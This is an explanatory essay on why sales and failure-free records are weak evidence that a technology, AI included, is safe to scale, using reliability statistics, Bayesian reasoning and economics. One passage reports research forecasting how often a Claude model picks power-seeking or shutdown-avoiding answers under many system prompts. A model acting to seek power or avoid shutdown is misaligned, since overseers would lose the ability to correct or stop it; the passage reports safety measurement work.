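# Commercial success as evidence that a technology is safe to scale

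## The inference from sales to safety, step by step

A technology is a commercial success when many people adopt it, pay for it and buy it again. This is evidence that it does something for its buyers, who would otherwise soon stop buying it. But people often go further and infer that the technology is reliable, that its makers and users can keep it under control, and that engineers can therefore build it bigger. The last inference is most tempting when the product belongs to a technical paradigm, a shared way of building a family of products, such as light-water reactors or large neural networks. Each success then looks like a reason to build a larger member of the family.

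Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that Goldman Sachs forecast more than $7 trillion of spending on scaling AI over five years. In the same article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks no one can scale AI safely, while Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir thinks people are capable of working out how.

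Written out in full, the inference runs like this:

1. Many people buy the product.
2. Buyers would leave if the product were unreliable or hard to control.
3. So the product is reliable and controllable.
4. So a larger version, built the same way, will be reliable and controllable too.

The first step is a matter of counting. The second is a claim about buyers, one version of which is that the market rewards safe AI. For this claim to hold, buyers have to notice failures, trace them to the product before the harm is large, and have an alternative to switch to.

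An example in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) shows how uneven buyers' knowledge can be. A railway might tolerate a signal that wrongly shows "stop" once every 10,000 hours, because the result is a delay, but a wrong "go" only once every 100 million hours, because the result might be a fatal crash. At those rates, the operator of a single signal would see a wrong "stop" about once a year, and would soon have a fair idea whether the maker had met that target. A wrong "go" would occur less than once every 11,000 years. Even if the signal wrongly showed "go" a hundred times as often as promised, the operator would most likely retire without seeing it happen, and would recommend the signal to a colleague.

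A sale also doesn't require the seller to promise reliability. The National Research Council noted that Apple and Adobe supplied software "as is" and "with all faults", and that Microsoft warranted only that its software would perform substantially as documented for 90 days. All three companies sold a great deal of software on those terms.

If buyers are as observant as the argument needs, sales give some support to the conclusion that the current product is reliable and controllable, because people have used it. Nobody has used the larger version, so someone can accept that conclusion and still consistently reject the forecast about the larger version. Anyone defending the forecast needs support for it besides the sales.

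The four steps also end at "reliable and controllable", but the question people care about is whether the technology is safe to scale.

### Usefulness, reliability, safety and controllability

Usefulness is how well a product does what its buyers want. Reliability is how rarely it fails at its intended task under stated conditions. Safety is how unlikely it is to cause serious harm to anyone, including people who didn't buy it. Controllability is whether people can correct, restrict or stop it when they need to.

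Official definitions distinguish reliability from safety. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, defines a product as reliable if it does what is required of it "without failure" for a set period under set conditions. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. An engineer can judge reliability by checking the product against a list of requirements, but judging safety requires looking at what happens to the people and things around it, including anything the list left out.

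A portable generator shows how the four properties can differ. It is very useful because it gives a household electricity when a storm cuts the power. Suppose it is also very reliable, starting on the first pull and running all night.

However, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC (2026), warns that generators produce lethal levels of carbon monoxide, a gas with no color or smell, and that nobody should run one in a garage or basement, even with the doors open. CPSC's *Winter Storms Aren't Over* reports nearly 100 deaths a year from this poisoning in the United States. An owner who always runs the generator outdoors, well away from the house, will never encounter this hazard and so will have no reason to complain about it.

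The generator's off switch works, but controllability also requires somebody to know when to use it. Carbon monoxide can knock people unconscious before they recognize the symptoms, so the person who needs the switch may be unable to reach it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes control as something exercised by "a human or another external agent", and adds that control should ideally pass to that agent within reasonable limits of time and complexity. The document is about AI systems, but a generator in a closed garage fails its condition about time.

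Newer generators shut off automatically when carbon monoxide builds up nearby, and CPSC advises buyers to look for that feature. They sometimes stop when an older model would have kept supplying power, so they are less reliable if reliability is measured only by hours of uninterrupted running. An old generator that stalled after ten minutes in a garage would kill fewer people than one that ran all night, even though it would be a worse product.

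Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." According to *System safety engineering* (2014), she objects that engineers conflate reliability with safety. Cars, chemical plants and weapons systems can be built from highly reliable components and still have destructive accidents that nobody anticipated.

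The landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993 is a clear example. The plane's software blocked reverse thrust unless both landing gears were under compression, which the designers took as the sign that the plane was on the ground. The plane landed in heavy wind and skimmed along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. According to the National Research Council, the software met its specification flawlessly, but the specification wrongly assumed that both landing gears would be compressed whenever the plane was on the ground.

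*Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a practitioner with more than 30 years in the reliability field, only partly agrees with Leveson. It quotes the line about necessity and sufficiency and grants that a reliable operation can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable, but it still holds that reliability and safety are correlated. That is surely true of some failures, since a car whose brakes often fail is both unreliable and dangerous. But the argument from sales needs more than a correlation, and the correlation is weakest for harms that occur while the product is working properly.

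So sales are good evidence that a technology is useful, and decent evidence that it is reliable if failures happen often enough for buyers to see them. How strongly sales support claims of safety and controllability depends on whether ordinary use tests those properties, and ordinary use of generators mostly doesn't.

### Two senses of scaling

"Scaling" can mean making the next version larger or more capable, or using the same version in many more places. The two raise different problems, and evidence that helps with one may not help with the other.

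The first consideration is the number of uses. The National Research Council describes a protection system for an industrial process that may fail no more than once in a thousand demands, assuming the plant calls on it no more than 10 times a year. At those rates, the owners would expect one failure in a century. If the plant in fact called on it 500 times a year, they would expect one every two years from the same device. In such a case, the Council advises taking the system out of service, or protecting it in some other way, until someone has redone the safety argument with the right numbers.

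Language models are an extreme case of the same thing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day. If query number *i* has a probability pᵢ of drawing out some harmful behavior, the chance of seeing that behavior at least once in *n* queries is

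1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing it, and a test of a million has about a 63% chance. A billion queries would produce it about a thousand times. A developer could run the 1,000-query test, see nothing, and correctly conclude that the model is reliable by any standard a single user would care about.

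Jones and colleagues also found a way to forecast some of this. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce the behavior, which can be small but above zero even for queries that look harmless after one answer. They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. The top scores lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers can extend the line to a much bigger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the top ten, and those for the single most dangerous query were too low in 34% of tests.

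The method assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use. Growth in the number of users often breaks that assumption, because new users bring new tasks and so change the operational profile, which is the engineering term for the mix of tasks and conditions in which a product is used. The method also assumes that the model stays the same, so a forecast for a larger model would need new measurements on that model.

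Evidence from a technology's past use may not apply once it is scaled up in size or capability. The National Research Council holds that "a modified system is a new system", and that its makers should re-examine the evidence for its dependability after every change. The Council considers this a greater problem for software than for physical materials such as steel. Physical materials behave continuously, so engineers can test a few points and infer what happens between them. Software may not behave continuously, and engineers rarely build the same software twice, so evidence about one system rarely applies to another. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket. When engineers reused it in the new Ariane 5, its assumptions about the operating environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

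Experience with the smaller version still has some value. The Council hopes that most of the case for the old system will be reusable after a change, once someone has checked it. To reuse it, a company needs an explanation of why the old product was safe and a reason to think that explanation still applies. A company that doubles the size of its generator can point to the carbon monoxide sensor and run the bigger engine in a closed room to see whether the sensor trips in time, but it cannot rely on how many small generators it sold. The larger product might even be safer than the smaller one, but sales of the smaller one would not settle that either.

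### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the standard tool for working out how far commercial success should change someone's opinion of a product. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A person multiplies their initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

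Suppose a safe technology has a 0.6 probability of commercial success, since many safe products sell poorly for other reasons. Suppose an unsafe one has only a 0.05 probability, since it tends to fail early, in front of its first buyers. Success is then 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 times as likely if the technology is safe. Someone who began at even odds should, after seeing the technology succeed, put the odds that it is safe at 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

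Now suppose the unsafe technology works well for years before it fails, or harms people so rarely that buyers do not connect the harm with the product, and it succeeds with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which raises a 50% prior probability of safety only to about 55%. The numbers are invented, but the gap between 92% and 55% comes entirely from different assumptions about how unsafe technologies fail. Sales could be identical in both cases, so we cannot use revenue to determine which assumption is right.

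Real uncertainty usually lies between the two cases, because an observer does not know which kind of unsafe technology to worry about.

| Share of unsafe technologies that fail early | Chance that an unsafe one succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Even odds of safety become |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 12 | 92% |
| Nine in ten | 0.095 | 6.3 | 86% |
| Half | 0.275 | 2.2 | 69% |
| None | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |

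Even a small share of late failures greatly weakens the inference. When one unsafe technology in ten fails late, the ratio drops by almost half. Of 1,000 unsafe technologies in that row, 900 fail early, and 45 of those succeed commercially anyway. The other 100 fail late, and 50 of those succeed. The market therefore removes most of the unsafe technologies, but more than half of those left cause harm late.

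The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially thought the technology had a 20% chance of being safe would raise that to 75% if unsafe technologies fail early, but only to 23% if they fail late. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same sales and still disagree.

These percentages apply to the current product. The estimate for the larger version also depends on the chance that it will be safe if the current one is. Suppose that chance is 80% and an unsafe product never has a safe successor. Even odds on the current product before any sales then mean a 40% chance that the larger one will be safe. Commercial success raises that to about 74% if unsafe technologies fail early, and to about 44% if they fail late. The 80% has to come from analysis or tests of the larger version, and sales of the current one don't change it.

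## What a record of use without failure can prove

Sales figures leave out how long people used a product and what went wrong while they did. A track record includes both, and the best possible one is a long period of use without failure. Statisticians who assess software for reactors and aircraft have worked out how much confidence such a record justifies, and it isn't very much for failures that are rare and serious.

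### The survival formula

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who research software reliability, asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) how confident anyone should be in a program that has run for, say, 1,000 hours without failing.

Software failures can be treated as a random process, even though software doesn't wear out and a program that fails in some exact circumstances will fail every time they recur. Nobody knows which circumstances those are or when they will next arise, so to an outside observer failures arrive at random, at some average rate λ per hour. The chance of getting through *t* hours without one is then e^(−λt).

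Nobody knows the failure rate λ either, so the observer has to start with a probability for each possible value and update it on the record. By Bayes' theorem, the updated probability of each value is proportional to its initial probability times the probability of the record given that value. The probability of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀), which is close to zero for high failure rates and close to one for low ones, so high rates become much less probable relative to low ones. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is the average of e^(−λt), weighted by the updated probabilities.

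Littlewood and Strigini describe the initial belief with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like failures already seen and hours already observed. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is then

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

To represent an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they give every value of λ equal weight, which amounts to setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0. The formula becomes

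t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A product that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000, and a 10% chance of surviving another 90,000. So the record is decent evidence about the near future but poor evidence about periods much longer than the record.

This matters a great deal for products that sell well, because the hours in the formula are hours of use across all copies. Suppose people use a product the same amount every year. After *n* years without failure, the chance of another is n/(n+1), which reaches 90% after nine years and keeps rising. Now suppose use triples every year. The first three years supply 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 units of use and the fourth adds 27, so after three clean years the chance of a clean fourth is 13/40, or about 33%. The chance stays below a third no matter how many clean years pass, because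 each new year brings just over twice as much use as all the earlier years combined.

The makers of a program don't start from total ignorance, because they know how they designed and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, and call the ignorant observer "rather unrealistic". They consider testers who have seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and who need it to have an even chance of lasting a million hours. Before the test begins, one set of initial beliefs that would justify approval (*a* = 0.11, *b* = 837.2) already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long. The 1,000 hours without failure raise this to 50%. The testers would need some scientific basis for their initial beliefs, since nearly all their confidence comes from them.

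Airliners must meet an even stricter requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. An observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years of flight on a single aircraft, for there to be even a 50% chance that the next billion would also be free of failure.

### Repairing faults as they appear

Most products fail now and then, and their makers fix what went wrong. Littlewood and Strigini show what happened when testers of a command and control system tried to reach very high reliability through a long series of repairs, using a statistical model to estimate the average time to the next failure after each one. Both time columns use the same units of running time.

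| Failures found so far | Total running time on test | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total testing rose almost twelvefold between the first row and the last, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini have consistently found the same pattern in other programs. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them first. The faults that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

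In data on several large systems, about a third of the leftover faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user could safely ignore such a fault, but it would cause about 200 errors a year across a million copies running around the clock.

Repairs can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without failure, which in effect starts a new record. In some large systems, engineers eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

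### From one product to a way of building

People who argue from commercial success to scaling often put their trust in a technical paradigm more than in any single product. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this case too. Treat each product built by a given method as one trial, and suppose the method has the same unknown chance of success each time. If an observer starts with no opinion about that chance and sees *n* successes in *n* trials, the expected chance of success next time is

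(n + 1) / (n + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next product succeeds after five successes in five trials is 6/7, or about 86%. The chance that the next five products all succeed is only 6/11, or about 55%. It would take 98 successes in a row to reach 99% for a single new product.

Each design counts as one trial here, however many copies of it people buy. A paradigm that has produced five designs and sold ten million units of each has been through five trials. More sales can make us surer that each of the five designs was a success, but they don't increase the number of trials.

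"Success" also means that the product met its very high reliability requirement. A product can sell well without anyone knowing whether it did. Counting even one success requires enough use of that product without failure, and the survival formula shows how much use that can be. Littlewood and Strigini note that most software development methods have little evidence of success in this sense, despite the strong claims people make for them.

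The formula also requires the new product to belong to the same population as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini think this assumption is often false, which would make their result too optimistic. They ask how similar the task of building automatic landing software is to that of building software that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The two have obvious things in common, and the same company might even build both, but no measure exists that would turn those common features into a number. Anyone who wants to use five safe small products as evidence about a large one has the same problem, because they have no way to calculate how much the difference in size should lower the formula's 6/7.

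The aviation software standards have perhaps the best record of any software development method, but experts disagree about what that record proves. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject most statistical models of software failure and prefer to rely on good development practice. They point to nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, the standards for airliner software. With about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no passenger aircraft had been lost because such software failed to implement its requirements correctly.

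Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record is "extraordinarily impressive", but reply that appealing to "30 years of experience" is itself a statistical argument, and a loosely stated one. A proper version would have to show that most of these systems met the one-in-a-billion target, and that they met it because they followed the standard. Someone who showed this could then roughly estimate the probability that the next aircraft would meet the target too.

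This seems right, and the count also covers only one failure mode, software that departs from its requirements. Daniels and Tudor themselves list accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe, including the Warsaw landing and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The record is strong evidence that the standard produces software that matches its specification, but much weaker evidence that the specification will be safe in the next aircraft.

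### How much use would be enough

Engineers and doctors often use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a product has gone through *n* uses without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the chance of failure per use is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

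A record of 10,000 hours without failure supports a claim of less than one failure in about 3,300 hours. That rate might be acceptable for a printer. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, an assessor would need three billion hours without failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that the standard methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software, and that models of how software improves through repair don't remove the need for it. Statistical methods also couldn't quantify the reliability of systems that run several separately written versions of a program so that the others can compensate if one fails. Part of the reason, Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others,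 so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

The best-known application to a consumer product is *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013.

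| What the driving has to show | For deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| What the rate is, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

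The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the death rate for human drivers. The larger figures allow for the deaths that real cars will sometimes cause. The tester therefore has to estimate a rate, and in both cases the driving would have to include nearly 100 deaths. Driving 11 billion miles would also give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover that distance.

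Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before they go on sale. Once the cars are on sale, ten thousand of them driving at the same rate would cover 11 billion miles in about five years, so wide adoption can eventually supply the evidence that testing couldn't. But passengers and everyone else on the road bear the risk while that evidence accumulates. Evidence about common harms also arrives sooner than evidence about rare ones, so a record like that of Waymo, whose driverless cars carry paying passengers, can settle questions about injuries long before questions about deaths.

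Counting failures can still be useful when the reliability target is modest. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software that shuts down the reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. It didn't need to be almost perfect because the designers had put a separate hard-wired system behind it. By the rule of three, about 3,000 test demands without a failure would be enough to show that the software met the target with 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence.

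### "Proven in use" and the operational profile

Some safety standards let a company cite its product's history as part of the case for using it in a critical role, an argument usually called "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a level from 1 to 4, with stricter limits on failures at higher levels. For existing software, Annex D of the 2010 edition gives the number of failure-free hours or demands that corresponds to each level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for road vehicles, also covers such arguments.

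In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) think Annex D leaves out most of what a user needs to know. They had heard from assessors that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" and read off a safety level. In their example, a client wants to use an operating system in a level 3 function, which must have less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. The rule of three requires 30 million hours without failure, and the client has detailed logs of about 100 million.

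Ladkin and Littlewood say that this generally won't work. They insist that the calculation is valid only if the distribution of inputs in the new use is identical to that in the old one, not just similar. An operating system's response depends on what it has already received, so everything that arrives between starting up and shutting down counts as a single input. Any such sequence has probably occurred at most once, and they can't see how anyone would show that future sequences will have the same distribution as past ones.

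They explain their strictness with an example of software that has a maintenance mode, which opens when someone enters a particular combination of inputs. No ordinary customer has entered that combination, so it does not appear in the supplier's log. A new customer's equipment happens to send it now and then, and each time the software stops doing its job. In every other respect, the new customer uses the software just as earlier customers did. In a real case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

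If a record of use counted only under literally identical conditions, hardly any general-purpose software could count as proven in use. A more practical reading is that the record is only as good as the argument that the new operational profile matches the old one. That argument is easy to make for a reactor's shutdown software, which handles one rare demand at a time and returns to the same starting state after each, so nuclear engineers widely accept simple statistics for it. The argument is much harder to make for a product whose buyers keep finding new uses for it. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software had a good record, but that record did not cover the flight path of Ariane 5.

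Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that the statistics themselves are usually wrong for software. They imagine a program whose only fault is that it mishandles February 29. If someone started it on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of February 28, 2020, and failed the next day. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake in sampling, because an assessor should test the program on all the dates it will encounter. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise replies that the examples break the model's conditions. Both replies are correct about the model, but an assessor has to know that the date matters before they can sample dates, and a buyer who looks only at the record would have no reason to suspect that it does.

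Commercial success would make the record in this example more misleading. If a million customers had run the program over those four years, the record would show 35 billion hours without failure, and every copy would then fail on the same day. Daniels and Tudor also point out that the formula treats a million copies running for one hour each the same as one copy running for a million hours, although the short runs can't show what happens in the second hour. When a product sells quickly, its record comes mostly from many copies that have each run for a short time.

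Littlewood and Strigini mention AT&T's telephone switches as proof that complex software can be extremely reliable. The switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, or 99.9994% uptime, until a large outage on January 15, 1990. Many switches can fail together because copies of a program share its faults, so even years of low average downtime per switch can give little warning of such an outage.

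The record also has to include every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, even of failures that other failures hide. Salako and Muhammad studied logs that show that something failed but not how. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that decides when to override the car's plan, for instance by braking. It can intervene when it shouldn't, which is usually a nuisance, or fail to intervene when it should, which can kill someone. They found that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

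Their monitor also shows that a failure can be hard to recognize. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to know whether the monitor was right. A seller who relies on complaints and returns usually has much less information than these logs contain.

### Getting more from a clean record

Because a record alone proves little about rare failures, several researchers have looked for defensible ways to add other evidence. The obvious way is to start from a stronger initial belief, based on how the makers designed and checked the product. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that earlier mileage calculations ignored this knowledge. But few assessors can say exactly how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and a convenient guess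 can produce whatever confidence they want.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits this problem. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this system has no dangerous faults". Many complete sets of initial beliefs fit that statement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* explains that the method then finds the least support that any of these sets gives the claim after *n* demands without failure. If the stated beliefs are sound and the model of failures fits, the true confidence can't be lower than that result.

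*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the method to plan the growth of a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The plan is meant to let a company start with a small fleet and expand it as its accident-free record grows, while keeping the chance of an accident within a chosen limit.

Suppose the assessor gives probability *P* to the vehicle having no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let *x* be the chance that it would have got through the record so far without an accident. The company wants to know about a future *k* times as long as that record. The chance of no accident is then

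(P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x).

The assessor doesn't know *x*, so they use the value that gives the lowest result. With *P* at 90% and a future five times as long as the past, that value is about 0.69, and the result is 94%. The most worrying vehicle is therefore one that fails just rarely enough to have probably avoided failure so far. It has a 69% chance of surviving the record but only about a 16% chance of surviving the future period.

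An observer who started from ignorance would have put the chance at one in six, so almost all of the 94% comes from the initial 90%. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air". An assessor who wants 95% confidence can start with a much weaker belief if the future period is short relative to the past. The initial belief has to be about 92% if the future is five times as long as the past, 82% if it is equally long, and 50% if it is a fifth as long.

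They use "confidence horizon" to mean the stretch of future use that the record supports. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without failure and then starts adding ten a month. Those two years amount to 120 vehicle-months, which support another 600. A fleet of five would take ten years to reach that limit, but the growing fleet reaches it in about ten months. Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months. If total use doubled every year, the horizon would stay at about two and a half years no matter how long the record became.

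This is probably the most useful answer to someone who wants to scale a product on the strength of its record, because it replaces an argument about trust with a schedule. But Bishop and colleagues report that conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the 275 million miles for self-driving cars to 69 million only for someone who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. The public also still bears whatever risk the chosen limit allows.

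*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to records with some failures. If the assessor has stated too few beliefs, any failure implies, in the worst case, that the software is almost completely unreliable. If the assessor has stated more, confidence can recover as use without failure accumulates again.

These calculations all apply to further use of the same product. Salako and Muhammad describe newer work that carries confidence over from an old version to a changed one, but only by assuming that the change was an improvement. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that a series of small improvements, each used long enough to build a convincing record, could lead to very high reliability if the effects of each change were simple and well understood. They doubted that this condition often holds for software,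 and it is even less likely to hold when engineers make a product ten times larger in one step.

We can also learn more from a record of use by measuring how close each use came to failing, as Jones and colleagues do with test queries to a language model. If they had known only that 900 queries produced no failures, they could have used the rule of three to put the failure rate below about 1 in 300, but measuring how close each query came to failing let them make forecasts for 90,000 queries.

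They also tried the method on behavior closer to controllability. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a Claude model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power or avoid shutdown. They used at most 1,000 sets to forecast how likely the model would be to choose that answer under the worst of up to 90,000 sets. On individual questions, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. They caution that answers to such questions might not match how a model behaves in open-ended work.

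The method extrapolates from a small test by assuming a particular shape for the rare end of the distribution, and its accuracy depends heavily on that shape being right. In the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a query would regularly draw out harmful content. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. When they instead assumed a log-normal distribution, a common choice in statistics, the typical error on the same data was a factor of 2,000 or more.

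Jones and colleagues have checked the method only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Attackers may also adapt to a model's refusals, so that later queries no longer resemble the ones in the test. The researchers therefore suggest that developers keep measuring near misses after release, to update the forecast before a failure occurs.

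## What economic theory says revenue can reveal about safety

Revenue is evidence about safety only if buyers respond to danger by buying less. Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied when buyers respond this way, though usually to differences in ordinary quality, such as whether a mechanic fixed the car. Most of their reasoning also applies to safety.

### Four conditions

Economists classify products by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces the classification to Phillip Nelson's work in 1970. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after consuming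 them. Medical treatment is a standard example, because a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether they needed it.

Most products have search, experience and credence features. A buyer can check a portable generator's wattage before buying it and learn how well it starts by using it, but most owners would struggle to judge the danger from carbon monoxide even after using it.

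For sales to carry information about safety, a dangerous product has to lose customers that a safe one would have kept. That requires four things:

1. The buyer bears the harm. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a buyer who escapes the cost has no selfish reason to leave.
2. The harm shows soon, before the product has already sold for years.
3. The buyer can trace the harm to the product.
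4. The buyer can switch to something safer.

A plane crash meets the first three conditions about as well as any harm can. Leaded gasoline, which sold for decades, met them poorly because much of its harm was slow and fell on people who hadn't bought the fuel. The fourth condition is easy to overlook when a whole technical paradigm shares a fault. Customers can then switch brands without reducing the paradigm's total revenue.

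All four conditions have to hold for the same harm, so modest doubts about each one compound. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If an unsafe product loses its market only when they all hold, and otherwise does as well as a safe one, a safe product is 1 / (1 − 0.41), or about 1.7, times as likely to succeed as an unsafe one. Commercial success would then raise a 50% probability of safety to 63%. If each condition had a 95% chance of holding, success would raise it to 84%.

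Success can even be evidence against safety. George Akerlof showed in 1970, using the used-car market, how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose buyers would pay $150 for a product they knew to be safe and $90 for one they knew to be unsafe, while the safe version costs $130 to make and the unsafe one $80. If half the products on sale are safe, buyers who can't tell the difference will pay the average, $120. The makers of the safe version lose $10 on every unit and leave the market. Buyers then lower their offer to $90, which is still profitable for makers of the unsafe version, so only the unsafe version stays on sale. If four in five products had been safe at the start, buyers would have paid $138 and the makers of the safe version could have stayed.

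### When repeat business keeps a seller honest

The main reason to expect sellers to maintain quality is that they want customers to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether that motive could sustain quality without the courts. In their model, managers care only about wealth, and buyers can't check quality beyond some minimum before they pay. But buyers talk to each other, so if a firm cheats one of them, they all know by the next period and stop buying its high-quality product.

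Even this is not enough, because perfect competition can push the price down until it only just covers the cost of good quality. An honest firm then earns no extra profit from future sales, so it loses nothing by cheating. The price has to be far enough above cost for the firm to have future profits worth protecting.

Suppose a safe product costs $80 to make, an unsafe one that looks identical costs $50, and the interest rate is 10%. The firm sells the same number each year. At a price of $83, an honest firm makes $3 per unit every year. If it cheated by selling the unsafe version, it would make an extra $30 per unit this year but lose the $3 every year after that. At 10% interest, $3 a year forever is worth exactly $30 today, so cheating and honesty are equally profitable. Honesty is the more profitable choice only if the price is above $83.

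This result depends on buyers finding out within a year. If they take *k* years, the firm collects the extra $30 in each of those years before losing anything, and the smallest markup that keeps it honest rises to 30 × (1.1ᵏ − 1).

| Years until buyers find out | Smallest markup that keeps the firm honest | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $83 |
| 5 | $18 | $98 |
| 10 | $48 | $128 |
| 20 | $172 | $252 |

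The markup also has to be higher when harm is hard to trace to the firm. If buyers have a one-in-ten chance each year of connecting the harm with the firm, the markup has to be $30, and if the chance is one in a hundred, $300. No markup is enough when the harm falls entirely on outsiders, because customers have no reason to leave when they learn of it.

Klein and Leffler acknowledge several of these limits. The price needed to keep firms honest rises if buyers forget or if new ones arrive who haven't heard the bad news. When buyers can't tell which firm made a product, one firm's cheating reduces sales for the whole industry. If everyone knows when a firm will stop producing, the firm will cheat in its last period. Buyers will expect this, so the period before becomes the last one that matters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the arrangement fails.

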